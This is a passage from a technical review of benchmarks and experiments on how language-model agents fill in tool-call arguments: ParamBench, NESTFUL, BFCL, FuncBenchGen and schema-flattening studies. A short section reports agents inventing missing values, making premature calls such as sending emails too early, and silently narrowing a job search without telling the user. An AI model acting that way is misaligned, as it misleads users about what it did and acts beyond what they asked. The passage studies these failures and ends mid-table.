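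An error class describes how a call differs from the correct one, but several causes can produce the same difference. If an agent writes "100" where the tool expects 100, the model may tend to output strings, the definition may not state the type, or the request may be misleading. Bandlamudi and colleagues recommend a repair for each class, and for wrong arguments it is always a change to the tool's definition. Their results show that the definition does matter, since adding an example cut Mistral-Large's type errors by 40 percentage points. But the model matters too, since Llama made type errors in more than twice as many runs as Mistral-Large on the same requests.

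Finding a cause requires changing one thing and running the task again, which Xiong and colleagues did with four models. For each model, they collected 600 runs with correct calls, then altered the inputs in 15 ways. Six of the changes affected the tool's documentation, four the user's request and five the output of an earlier tool. They counted a failure when the new call differed from the original.

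| Change to the input | Failure | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | ToolLLaMA-v2 | Qwen2.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parameter's value removed from the request | Task deviation | 58.2% | 51.3% | 55.2% | 41.7% |
| Types in the documentation made wrong | Specification mismatch | 23.2% | 24.0% | 21.5% | 20.5% |
| Descriptions replaced with another tool's | Task deviation | 27.8% | 26.0% | 18.7% | 11.7% |
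| Descriptions of required parameters removed | Missing information | 9.7% | 15.3% | 22.2% | 5.3% |
| Field names in outputs changed to camel case | Task deviation | 19.0% | 20.2% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Changing `route_id` to `routeId`, as in the last row, should make little difference, yet GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini departed from the task in about a fifth of these runs. Xiong and colleagues do not report a rerun with unchanged inputs, so part of every figure may be ordinary variation between runs. If the last row roughly measures that variation, removing a value from the request added about 39 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, not 58. The evidence is clearest for ToolLLaMA-v2, whose rate rose from almost nothing to 55%.

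By the same comparison, false descriptions added between 5 and 18 points. That effect is smaller, but the problem is probably more common, since Wang and colleagues' survey of MCP servers found far more wrong meanings than wrong types. When an agent follows a false type in the documentation, its call no longer matches the original, and the study counts this as a failure. The result for wrong types therefore shows that models tend to trust the documentation, which is normally what a developer wants.

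Invented parameter names stayed below 4% under all 15 changes. Xiong and colleagues infer that such names come mainly from limitations of the models. But inputs could still influence this error, even though none of those changes increased it. In IBM's test, including one example in the definition reduced invented names from 21% of runs to 1%.

One failure can also lead to another. Xiong and colleagues found several classes of error together in more than half of the failed runs, and Agarwal and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-405B's type errors often turned into missing parameters. A table of error rates lists such linked errors as separate problems, even when one fix would remove both.

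### Guessing at missing information

Sometimes a tool requires a value that the user has not supplied. The agent can't get it by filling in the schema more carefully, so it should ask the user, look the value up or use a sensible default. Many agents invent a value instead. Error schemes usually classify this as a wrong value, which hides the earlier mistake of making the call at all.

Farn and Shin (2023), in *TOOLTALK*, counted such cases separately. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 78 conversations with simulated tools for email, calendars and similar tasks. If a user said only "I want to create an event", a model might immediately call the calendar tool with made-up details. These premature calls accounted for 27% of the 67 turns that GPT-3.5 failed and 32% of the 50 that GPT-4 failed. When the invented values caused an error, the models tended to invent more. Premature searches do little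 harm, but an email sent too early can go to the wrong person. The models also sometimes made up a colleague's address when another tool could have supplied it, which Farn and Shin classed as faulty planning.

In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied how users' requests cause errors. Ten volunteers wrote 1,000 requests for 100 real APIs. Of the defective requests, 56% lacked essential information; one, for example, asked for an alarm without giving a time. The researchers do not report how many of the 1,000 requests were defective, so the 56% does not show how often users omit essential information. They then removed information from clear requests and tested whether models would ask for it, first with an ordinary step-by-step prompt and then with one that told the models to ask when something was missing.

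| Model | Asked the right question: ordinary prompt | With prompt to ask | Made the correct calls: ordinary prompt | With prompt to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 94% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 90% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 54% | 26% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 80% | 22% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 78% | 16% | 54% |

Wang, Shi and colleagues attribute the guessing to the way models learn, by predicting the next token, but their experiment does not test that explanation. The results for o3-mini point to a more immediate cause, which is that the model could recognise missing information but did not ask about it by default. With no change in training, it never asked the right question under the ordinary prompt but asked it in 78% of cases under the better prompt. Asking solved only part of the problem, since even with the better prompt the models made the correct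 calls in 50% to 62% of cases.

An agent that asked about every empty field would be unusable on an interface with 41 parameters. The grading instructions in *UniACE* (2026) therefore accept questions, reasonable defaults and correct inferences from context, but penalise invented values and silent assumptions about anything critical. It can be hard to tell an acceptable default from a penalised assumption. In one of Xiong and colleagues' examples, a project manager asked for jobs in the tech industry without naming a country, and the agent restricted the search to the United States. The tool returned real vacancies, and the agent did not mention the restriction in its answer.

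## Benchmarks that score argument values

IBM's agents nearly always chose the right tool but filled in its arguments badly. ParamBench, which Yu and colleagues released in August 2026, tests this problem directly by giving the model the right tool and scoring only the arguments. It covers 81 cloud-network APIs and has 1,022 instances, each containing an instruction, the schema of one tool and the outputs of any earlier calls. A program compares the model's arguments with a reference answer.

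Some instances are steps that a diagnostic agent took while investigating cloud-network faults, with arguments that people had verified. The rest, including most of the hard ones, come from a pipeline that starts from an API's schema and generates an instruction, some earlier outputs and the reference arguments.

### Three structural difficulties

Yu and colleagues built ParamBench around deep nesting, conditional dependencies and cross-call derivation. In a deeply nested argument such as the route query's filter, the model has to put each value at the right depth, even if constrained decoding keeps the brackets matched.

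A conditional dependency gives one schema several valid shapes. In one example, a call needs a `peerInfo` object only when its `type` is "VBR", the code for a virtual border router. The model therefore has to determine the type before it can tell which other fields to write.

In cross-call derivation, the model must get the value from the output of an earlier call because the instruction does not contain it. For example, to list the virtual switches in a private network, a model has to take the network's `VpcId` from the output of DescribeVpcs and pass it to DescribeVSwitches. If the account has several networks, the output contains several identifiers, and any of them would fit the schema. Yu and colleagues report that models frequently take the wrong field or the wrong item in a list.

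### The five difficulty levels

A program assigns each instance a level using four numbers: how deeply the required fields are nested, how many fields depend on the value of another field, how many values come from earlier outputs, and how deeply those values are nested in the outputs. It checks the levels in order and assigns the first one that fits.

| Level | Nesting | Conditional dependencies | Values from earlier outputs | Instances |
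|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | None | None | None | 102 |
| L2 | At most 1 level | None | At most 1, at the top of the output | 198 |
| L3 | At most 2 levels | None | Any | 208 |
| L4 | At most 3 levels | At least 1 | Any | 256 |
| L5 | Anything else | Anything else | Any | 258 |

The rule requires no human judgement, but it measures the three difficulties unevenly. Only nesting can raise a call to L5, and it takes at least three levels, or four if the call also has a conditional dependency. Values from earlier outputs only help decide whether a call is L1, L2 or L3. A flat call that needs ten identifiers from deep inside earlier outputs would be L3, below a flat call with a single conditional dependency, which would be L4.

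Yu and colleagues print one L5 instance, which shows how much inference a short call can require. A MySQL database has been triggering slow-query alerts. The user asks for its query and transaction rates, slow-query count, and memory and processor use from 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time "today". The tool is DescribeDBInstancePerformance, and the reference answer has four arguments.

| Argument | Reference value | How the model gets it |
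|---|---|---|
| `DBInstanceId` | An identifier beginning with `rm-` | Copies it from the output of an earlier DescribeDBInstances call |
| `Key` | `DB_QPSTPS`, `DB_SlowLogs` and `DB_MemCpuUsage`, in one string | Translates the three requested measurements into metric names |
| `StartTime` | 19:00 UTC on 3 June 2026 | Subtracts eight hours from 03:00 |
| `EndTime` | 01:00 UTC on 4 June 2026 | Subtracts eight hours from 09:00 |

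The instruction gives no date, so the model has to work out what "today" means. An earlier call returned an alert stamped 00:17 UTC on 4 June, or 08:17 the same day in Beijing. The requested period therefore starts on 4 June in Beijing but on 3 June in UTC. The alert also lists 19:02 UTC as the time the slow queries began. A model that used this as the start time would miss two minutes of data and fail the instance.

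None of these four arguments is nested. Under the published rule, the call should be L3, or L4 if it has a conditional dependency, so its L5 label appears to be a mistake. This is a reason to treat the levels as approximate, though one example does not show how common such mistakes are. Yu and colleagues report scores by level only for a small model, Qwen3-8B. After fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled calls, it got 85% of the L1 calls entirely right and none of the L5 calls. There were only 20 test calls at L1 and 52 at L5, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

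### Exact match on complex and simple tools

Yu and colleagues tested four frontier models on 293 ParamBench instances, covering 24 of the APIs, and on records from six older benchmarks. They converted the older records to the same form, with the tool already chosen, so the study is the closest available to a like-for-like comparison of complex and simple tools.

Two of the older benchmarks, Seal-Tools and xLAM, consist of automatically generated calls. Yu and colleagues describe the arguments in Seal-Tools as largely flat. *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) instead chains small functions, so that the result of one becomes an argument of the next. The table gives exact match followed by field-level F1, both in per cent, for prompts without examples.

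| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen-3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParamBench | 29.4 / 77.2 | 32.4 / 76.2 | 36.5 / 73.8 | 39.2 / 67.5 |
| NESTFUL | 33.4 / 44.8 | 28.2 / 39.5 | 27.8 / 38.1 | 27.4 / 38.9 |
| Seal-Tools | 76.8 / 87.3 | 76.4 / 87.7 | 76.6 / 88.2 | 77.6 / 88.0 |
| xLAM | 81.6 / 89.2 | 78.2 / 86.4 | 82.6 / 89.6 | 84.0 / 90.0 |

The models got 29% to 39% of ParamBench calls entirely right, compared with 76% to 84% on Seal-Tools and xLAM. Including three examples in the prompt helped a little, but the best ParamBench score was only 41.3%, by GPT-5.4. With 293 calls, chance could move each score by about five points either way, so the order of the four models is uncertain. Variation of that size is far too small to explain the gap of 38 points or more between ParamBench and the other two benchmarks.

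The gap in F1 is much smaller than the gap in exact match. The models got most fields right on ParamBench, with F1 between 68% and 77%, compared with 86% to 90% on the two simpler sets. Their shortfall from 100% was roughly two to three times as large on ParamBench. Exact match magnifies this difference when calls are longer. If errors were independent, Claude Opus 4.7's F1 and exact-match scores would imply about five fields per call on ParamBench and about two on the simpler sets. This estimate is rough because errors cluster, but it suggests that harder fields and longer calls both contribute to the exact-match gap.

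A call that fails on ParamBench is usually close to correct. Claude Opus 4.7's failed calls still had an F1 of about 68%, if F1 is an average over calls. A read-only query with a small error might return slightly wrong data, but one wrong field could cause damage in a call that changes a network.

NESTFUL's exact-match scores are about as low as ParamBench's, but for a different reason. Most of its 1,861 problems are arithmetic. In one, the model must find the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster 3.4 feet on a side. The reference solution calls four tools: one finds the poster's area, the next two divide it by 2 and by pi, and the last takes a square root. Each tool accepts one or two numbers, so the schemas are simple. The difficulty is in connecting the calls, so NESTFUL provides evidence about how well models derive arguments from earlier calls, but very little about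 how well they read complex schemas.

Even that evidence is confounded by notation. When an argument depends on an earlier call, NESTFUL's reference answers use a label such as `$var_0.result$` to stand for that call's result. A model that wrote the correct area, 11.56, instead of the label would presumably fail. Yu and colleagues' prompt tells the model to follow the notation in the examples or context, but a prompt without examples may not make the notation clear. Basu and colleagues found examples crucial for the 18 open models they tested, which to their knowledge had never been trained on these labels. Three examples raised the frontier models' scores by 4 to 9 points, to between 31% and 42%. So either the notation explains only part of the failures, or three examples were not enough to teach it.

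### How strict scoring affects the results

A model that listed the database query's three metrics in a different order would fail under exact match, although the service would probably return the same data. Yu and colleagues do not report how often this happened on ParamBench. Results on another benchmark, NESTFUL, suggest the effect can be large. GPT-4o matched the whole reference sequence in 28% of problems but reached the right final answer in 60%, because many problems can be solved in more than one way. Part of that gap comes from GPT-4o using a different sequence of tools, which cannot happen when a benchmark fixes the tool.

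*ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a more tolerant score. Its 1,000 travel-planning tasks use 43 real Booking.com APIs and require about five calls each. A call counts as correct if it is identical to the reference, gets the same response from the API, or if GPT-4o judges it equivalent. A call can therefore use "NY" for "New York" or spell out a default value and still be correct. By this standard, GPT-4o got 81% of calls right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 79%, even though they also had to choose the tools.

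In Yu and colleagues' version of ComplexFuncBench, the four much newer models got only 35% to 43% of calls right without examples. Newer models are unlikely to be so much worse at the task, and exact match probably accounts for some of the difference. Another cause is that Yu and colleagues cut each earlier output to 280 characters in the six older benchmarks. Some argument values in ComplexFuncBench are nearly 600 characters long, and a model cannot copy a value that is missing from its input. The cut matters less for NESTFUL's arithmetic, where an output is usually a single number.

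Some failures come from unfamiliarity with a benchmark's conventions. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used test that parses a call into a tree and compares its parts with the accepted answers, without running the call. GPT-5.4's formatting failure on BFCL, which three examples fixed, is an extreme case. Giving the other three models three examples raised their scores from between 51% and 54% to about 63%. An 8-billion-parameter model that Yu and colleagues had trained partly on BFCL records scored 76%, ahead of all four. It probably did so because it had learned the style of BFCL's reference answers, not because it understands the tools better than Claude Opus 4.7 does.

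Conventions seem to explain less of the result on ParamBench, where the small model scored 29% after the same training, no higher than the frontier models. But ParamBench's test set contains only APIs absent from its training set, so the model had less chance to learn how their reference answers look.

The reference answers may also contain errors. The pipeline kept a generated instance if its required fields were present, its reference arguments fitted the schema and its level matched its structure. A reference answer with the wrong metric name or time zone could pass all three tests, and a model that answered correctly would then lose the point. The schema check was the main one, but only 2.1% of the failed calls in Yu and colleagues' audit violated the schema. GPT-5.4's unparseable BFCL calls show that this figure cannot hold for every test, but if it is roughly right for ParamBench, checking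 a call against its schema catches almost no wrong values. Yu and colleagues do not report a human review of the generated answers.

### Differences between ParamBench and real work

In some ways, ParamBench is easier than using the same APIs in practice. The model does not have to find the right tool, and in the instances Yu and colleagues took from real investigations, the earlier outputs contain only the fields the call needs. Trimming the outputs removes much of the searching that makes cross-call derivation difficult, so a model that copies an identifier correctly from a trimmed output might still miss it in the full one.

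Other differences affect the comparison with simple tools. ParamBench's instructions are in Chinese, and its prompt asks the model to write a structured analysis along with the arguments, while the prompt for the older benchmarks asks only for the arguments. Seal-Tools and xLAM date from 2024, so the frontier models may have seen some of their answers in training, whereas ParamBench was new. These differences seem too small to account for a gap of around 40 points, but the gap cannot all be due to the schemas.

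ParamBench also covers a single field, cloud networking, and its APIs have their own codes and abbreviations. A customer-records system might have equally deep nesting and more familiar terms. ComplexFuncBench provides a partial check, because it finds similar difficulties in travel booking. Zhong and colleagues analysed the errors of four models and found that wrong values made up a large share in each, reaching 78.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. Two of the parameters with relatively high error rates were `filter` and `legs`:

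- A search for hotels with a pool and free wifi needs the filter codes `facility::433` and `facility::107`, which the model has to fetch with another tool. GLM-4-Long got this parameter wrong more than 40% of the time.
- A multi-stop flight search takes a list of objects, each with an origin, a destination and a date. The model has to assemble them from the request and earlier outputs. Qwen2.5-72B got this parameter wrong 38.1% of the time.

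Zhong and colleagues also report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o often copied the wrong `slug`, an identifier for a tourist attraction, because they missed a relationship between parameters that the tool's description explained. These models are about two years old, so the rates are out of date. The pattern is still useful because the errors were common in nested and derived values even after annotators corrected the tools' descriptions.

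### Moving complexity from arguments to tools

A developer can simplify a tool's arguments by splitting the tool into several. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi et al., 2025) has three sets of tools for answering questions about the same 11 databases. The first set has seven general tools, such as `filter_data`, whose arguments specify a column and a condition. The second has a separate tool for each condition, such as `select_data_equal_to`, and a separate data retrieval tool for each column. The third has tailor-made tools that can each answer a question in one call.

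| | General tools | Split tools | Tailor-made tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools offered per question | 7 | 49 | 125 |
| Calls needed | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Arguments to fill | 3.29 | 0.05 | 1.38 |
| Best completion rate | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| GPT-4o's completion rate | 3% | 9% | 38% |
| GPT-4o's completion rate as an agent | 15% | 12% | 50% |

Splitting the tools removed almost all the arguments but left completion rates low. When GPT-4o worked as an agent, seeing each result before making the next call, it did slightly worse with the split tools than with the general ones. The large improvement came with the tailor-made tools, which need no chaining. This suggests simpler arguments help little if the model must still plan a sequence of calls and choose from a longer list. However, the tailor-made tools also have most of the reasoning built in, and a company could not write one for every question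 its staff might ask.

These figures are poor evidence about argument values alone, because most failures with the general tools came from the output format that models had to use for chaining calls. Elder and colleagues also scored arguments separately, in cases where the model had chosen the right tool. DeepSeek-V3, which had the highest completion rate with the general tools, had an argument F1 of 0.67 with those tools and 0.76 with the tailor-made ones. Elder and colleagues write that the main challenge with the general tools was understanding the names and descriptions of the database columns.

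Song, Lothritz and colleagues (2025), in *CallNavi*, separated the two kinds of error more directly. Their 729 questions cover ten fields, such as banking and aviation, with up to 115 tools to choose from. They asked each model once for only the list of tools and once for the complete calls. Easy questions need one call, medium questions need several independent calls, and hard questions need calls that depend on one another.

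| GPT-4o's exact match | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tools | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| Complete calls | 80% | 64% | 39% |

On easy questions, GPT-4o almost always named the right tool, so most of its failures were in the arguments or the structure of the call. On hard questions, it failed to choose and order the tools correctly 39% of the time, even before counting errors in arguments. Song and colleagues exclude values that depend on an earlier call from the strict comparison, so trouble copying those values does not explain the low score for complete calls on hard questions. GPT-4o also wrote the initial versions of the tools and the easy questions, which may have made them easier for it to understand.

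### Scores for newer models

ParamBench's published results stop at models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. For slightly newer models, the available scores come from BFCL, whose tools are generally simpler. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 got every required call and argument right in 84.8% of BFCL entries. In Yu and colleagues' version of BFCL, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53.5% without examples. The two tests used different entries and scoring rules, which probably explain more of the gap between the scores than the change of model does.

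The same study compared ordinary JSON calls with programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes code that calls the tools. Two models in the GPT-5.6 family, Sol and Terra, each scored 10.6 points higher with code. Three older OpenAI models scored 20 to 27 points lower with code. Since the tasks were the same, a model's score on arguments partly reflects how well it handles the required format.

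Scores also depend heavily on the mix of easy and hard requests. In *PluginEval* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model at every level of difficulty. Of the requests that needed a tool, it handled 67.6% correctly overall but only 10.8% of the hard ones. It chose the right tool but got the arguments wrong in 18.5% of requests. Errors involving times or dates made up about half of these and were more common than either all other wrong values or missing arguments.

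## Experiments that change the schema or the list of tools

ParamBench's difficulty levels combine nesting, conditional dependencies and values from earlier calls, so its scores cannot show which of these causes the errors. To find out, researchers have to change one property of a tool or task and keep the rest the same. Such experiments suggest that a single level of nesting does little harm, but that long tool lists and long chains of calls can do a lot of harm. Nearly all these experiments use simple or invented tools, so they are better for isolating causes than for predicting error rates on an enterprise interface.

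### The same tools in 32 versions

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, started with 168 simulated operations in 12 fields, such as heating, calendars and car navigation. They wrote 2,748 requests that each need one to six calls, then generated 31 alternative versions of the tool schemas. A program translated every call back into the original operations, so every version could do the same things. Nine open-weight models attempted the requests with all 32 versions, and two closed models, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, attempted them with 13. An attempt succeeded only if the model carried out exactly the right operations with the right arguments. If a call violated the schema, the model received an error and could try again.

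The figures for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, show how unequal the effects were.

| Version | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `set_thermostat` with a zone, mode and temperature | 77% |
| Nested arguments | The same three fields inside an `options` object | 77% |
| No descriptions | Only names, types and allowed values | 78% |
| Split tools | `set_thermostat_mode_heat`, `set_thermostat_mode_cool` and so on | 76% |
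| Merged tools | One `execute` tool for everything in a field | 36% |
| Lookup first | A separate call that turns the zone into a reference | 77% |
| Transaction | A call to begin, one for each argument and one to commit | 28% |
| Schema discovery | A call that lists the available methods before any can run | 7% |

Neither nesting the arguments nor removing the descriptions changed any model's score much. Even without descriptions, though, these tools have names like `set_thermostat`, and two-thirds of their arguments come from a fixed list. Removing the descriptions would presumably lower scores more on an interface full of internal codes.

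Merging tools lowered scores much more. A merged tool has an `operation` field that selects one of about a dozen functions. In one version, each function's parameters had their own prefixed names, such as `set_thermostat::zone`, and the median loss was 19 points. In another, all the functions shared one nested `arguments` object, and every model lost between 19 and 73 points. Even the Qwen3.5 models, which lost less than 7 points with the prefixed names, fell to between 20% and 25%.

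Nesting may not be the only cause of this drop, because the shared object also leaves out information. The prefixes show which operation uses each field, but the shared object lists every function's fields together without making that clear. Liu and colleagues tried a third version that restores this link by giving each function its own nested object. When they merged small groups of related functions, scores fell by 0 to 32 points with separate objects, compared with 29 to 60 with the shared object. The missing link, which resembles the conditional dependencies that Yu and colleagues describe in cloud APIs, therefore probably hurts performance more than the nesting does. However, when all the functions in a subject area were merged into one tool, separate objects were the worst of the three versions for three of the models.

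The pattern held when the researchers rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks, including BFCL. Changing how a single tool was written moved Qwen3.5-27B's score by at most 10 points, while heavy merging lowered it by at least 26 points on three of the benchmarks. But the tools in the main experiment had at most four arguments, all required, and only one level of nesting, so the results do not show what happens with 16 mostly optional parameters, or with lists inside objects inside lists.

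The damage also varied so much between models that a developer could not safely predict it for one model from another's results. Liu and colleagues found that running about 100 of the actual requests on each version ranked the versions almost as well as running all 2,748, with a correlation of 0.81.

### Composio's 47% gain from flattening

In its survey of MCP servers, Microsoft cites a much larger effect of nesting. It reports that Composio, which supplies ready-made tools for agents, improved tool calling by 47% by flattening parameters. The figure appears to come from a test that Composio ran in 2024.

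*Improving GPT 4 Function Calling Accuracy* (Ganatra, 2024) describes Composio's test, which used 50 requests and eight functions from ClickUp, a task-management service. Some functions had nested settings, such as an `enabled` field within `features.due_dates`. Flattening turned this field into a top-level parameter, `features__due_dates__enabled`. Composio's follow-up, *Function Calling Optimizations (GPT4 vs Opus vs Haiku vs Sonnet)* (Saha, 2024), gives the scores for six models.

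| Model | Nested | Flattened |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-turbo-preview | 36% | 53% |
| gpt-4-turbo | 36% | 49% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 35% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 48% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 42% | 50% |

The closest match to Microsoft's figure is the 17-point gain for gpt-4-turbo-preview, which is 46% of its original score. The Claude models changed much less. Out of 50 requests, Haiku gained the equivalent of one correct request, Sonnet lost one, and Opus gained four. The large effect appeared only in OpenAI's models, all of which are now more than two years old.

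The flattened schema for creating a ClickUp space also differed from the nested one in its required fields and descriptions. The nested schema required `features` but none of the five settings inside it. The flattened schema required all five and added a description for each. A reference answer that Ganatra prints includes all five settings, even though every one is false. GPT-4 may have improved because the new schema required fields that it had been leaving out. A fair test of nesting would have compared the flattened schema with a nested one that had the same required fields and descriptions.

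### Renaming tools and parameters

Small models sometimes call a tool that does not exist because they write a likely name for it instead of its real one. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) renamed the tools to match the names a model tends to write. Their method prompts the model 32 times to name a tool or parameter from its description. It then picks the name with the most close variants among the others, on the theory that a model repeats patterns it saw often in training. Two names count as close if the number of character edits between them is at most a fifth of the length of the longest name generated. For `DietTool`, the method chose `diet_insights`. A lookup table can convert the new names back, so the underlying software does not have to change.

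The table shows results on RoTBench, a set of 105 requests, first with the original names and then with the new ones. "Right parameters" means the model chose the correct set of parameters, whether or not it gave them the correct values.

| Model | Right tool | Right parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56% → 63% | 20% → 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% → 69% | 17% → 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% → 74% | 28% → 27% |
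| GPT-4.1-mini | 79% → 83% | 58% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% → 85% | 56% → 63% |

Renaming mainly helped the small models choose a tool. The evidence that it helps with parameters is weaker. When Lee and colleagues renamed only the parameters, Llama-3.2-3B got four more of the 105 requests right, and Llama-3.1-8B did not improve.

Among larger models, Llama-3.3-70B barely changed, but GPT-4.1-mini gained 12 points on a different set of requests that needed several tools. Liu and colleagues replaced tool names with codes such as `fn_1748c5` but kept the descriptions. Among their nine open models, this hurt only the smallest Qwen2.5, which suggests that a clear description can make up for a bad name. Neither study tested the effect of names on a current frontier model.

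It is also unclear whether the new names worked because they were familiar to the model or because they were better names. Two PhD-level annotators renamed one set of tools by hand. On requests with several similar tools to choose from, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 62% to 69% with their names and to 70% with the automatic ones. People with software experience also found the automatic names easier to understand in 52% of comparisons and the originals easier in 10%. One tool's name changed from `Figlet` to `ascii_converter`, which would help almost any reader.

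### Lists of up to 741 tools

A model that can use every tool in a short list may still fail when the list grows. Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LongFuncEval* with 858 requests from BFCL. They added randomly chosen functions from the same benchmark to make lists ranging from 8,000 tokens (about 49 tools) to 120,000 tokens (about 741 tools). They also moved the right tool to different positions in the list. The table gives each model's best score on BFCL's simplest requests and the range of its scores across positions in the longest lists.

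| Model | Best score | With 120,000 tokens of tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 74–83% |
| ToolACE-8B | 92% | 28–71% |
| BitAgent-8B | 92% | 12–57% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 14–45% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 19–32% |

Kate and colleagues report that the drops ranged from about 8% to 86%, excluding Mistral-Large, whose performance collapsed completely. When asked for the greatest common divisor of 12 and 15, Mistral-Large wrote out more than a hundred subtractions instead of calling the tool. The paper's percentages do not always follow from its scores, so the scores are more reliable. ToolACE-8B, BitAgent-8B and Llama-3.1-70B tended to do better when the right tool came late in the longest lists, while Granite-3.1-8B did worst when that tool was in the middle.

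The experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of tools from the effect of the length of the text, because both grew together. It is also easier in one respect than a real cloud catalogue, because most randomly chosen functions are unrelated to the request. The definitions average only about 160 tokens each, so a list of tools like the route query, which has 16 documented parameters, would reach the same length with far fewer tools.

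Most of these models date from 2024, but newer ones still have trouble with long lists. In Liu and colleagues' September 2026 experiment, most versions of the tool list offered only the 13 to 18 tools in the request's field, while a few covered all 168 operations. The scores of gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash each varied by 32 points across versions, and both models scored lowest on versions that covered all the operations. Those versions also merged the tools or added prefixes to their names, so the longer list may not explain the whole drop.

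One remedy is to show the model fewer tools at a time. According to Microsoft, OpenAI suggests fewer than 20. An application can also let the model search for tool definitions as needed. *The Composability Tax* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, reports that Anthropic's version of this search raised Claude Opus 4's score from 49% to 74% on tests with large collections of tools. These figures are second-hand, and the post does not describe the tests.

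### Chains of calls through a hidden graph

Cross-call derivation adds another difficulty, because the model has to work out which tools to call and in what order. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, an ICLR 2026 conference paper, introduced FuncBenchGen to vary this difficulty directly. A program first draws a hidden graph in which each point is a function and each arrow means that one function needs another's output. It then turns every point into a tool with a random name:

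```text
func_yep: takes   type_uxe, subtype_muw
          returns type_beo, subtype_dej
func_ayj: takes   type_beo, subtype_dej
          returns type_wdc, subtype_uqq
```

The model receives the definitions and some starting values, such as `mfmjsy = 731`, and has to find the value of a target variable. It does not receive the graph, so it must infer from the matching types that `func_yep` comes before `func_ayj`. If any input to a function is wrong, the function returns a random number without an error message, and a model that does not detect this will use the wrong number in later calls. Because the program invents the functions for each test, a model cannot have memorised them.

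| Model | 5 calls needed | 10 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Much of the drop comes from errors adding up over more calls. If all calls in a task had the same independent chance of success, GPT-5's scores would imply a success rate of about 94% per call in the five-call tasks and 91% in the longer ones.

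The order of the calls matters as well as their number. Maekawa and colleagues varied the depth of the graph (the length of its longest chain) while keeping the number of necessary functions at ten. At depth 1, where nine functions feed directly into the last, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of the tasks. At depths of 4 to 8, it solved fewer than 30%. GPT-5 also depended on reasoning. At the minimum reasoning setting, it solved fewer than 20% of the five-call tasks whenever the list included irrelevant functions.

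Irrelevant functions did the most harm when they were connected to the solution, that is, when they accepted the output of a function the model needed. The researchers suggest that shared variables make it hard to tell the useful path from the useless one. A model working forward from the values it has can call a connected irrelevant function as easily as a necessary one, and the result looks like progress. In one failed run, GPT-5 called the irrelevant `func_pbb` and passed its result to a function that needed the result of `func_hoj`, even though it already had the correct value. Each variable has its own subtype, so checking the subtypes would have prevented the mistake.

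Irrelevant functions with no connection to the solution had less consistent effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with them than with no irrelevant functions, while GPT-5 did better. The baseline without irrelevant functions is noisy, with only 45 runs for the ten-call tasks, so the comparison between connected and unconnected irrelevant functions is more reliable.

### Wrong and outdated values

Almost every error in FuncBenchGen was in a well-formed call. For GPT-5, about 80% of errors came from using a variable before finding its value, and the other 20% from giving the wrong value for a variable it had already found. The pattern was similar in the other models, where the first kind of error made up at least two-thirds of each model's total. Every argument was an integer, so a schema check would have accepted the wrong numbers.

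Maekawa and colleagues then made each function return a list of all the values found so far along with its own result. The list only repeated values the model had already received, including any wrong ones. On five-call tasks with up to 40 connected irrelevant functions, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%, while Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved slightly or got slightly worse. The gain for GPT-5 suggests that part of its difficulty was keeping track of values. A developer could do the same with a small wrapper around real tools, though the list would be much longer with wide enterprise outputs than with three-digit numbers.

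FuncBenchGen probably overstates how often models fail on real chains of calls, because real tools have meaningful names and often return errors. Newer models may also fail less often. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, most of the older models' scores fell close to zero on the transaction and schema-discovery versions, but the newest open models handled them. Having to look up a reference first did not lower the scores of models that managed the extra call, so a dependency between calls does not always hurt performance.

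### Longer conversations

In a long conversation, the value a model needs may be tens of thousands of tokens back. Kate and colleagues placed a fact, such as the location of an office, near the start of 100 travel-planning conversations and later asked for a tool call that depended on it. The fact appeared either in the user's words or in the JSON output of an earlier tool call. They compared four conversation lengths, from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens.

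| Model | User's words: 10,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens | Tool output: 10,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96% | 99% | 38% | 19% |
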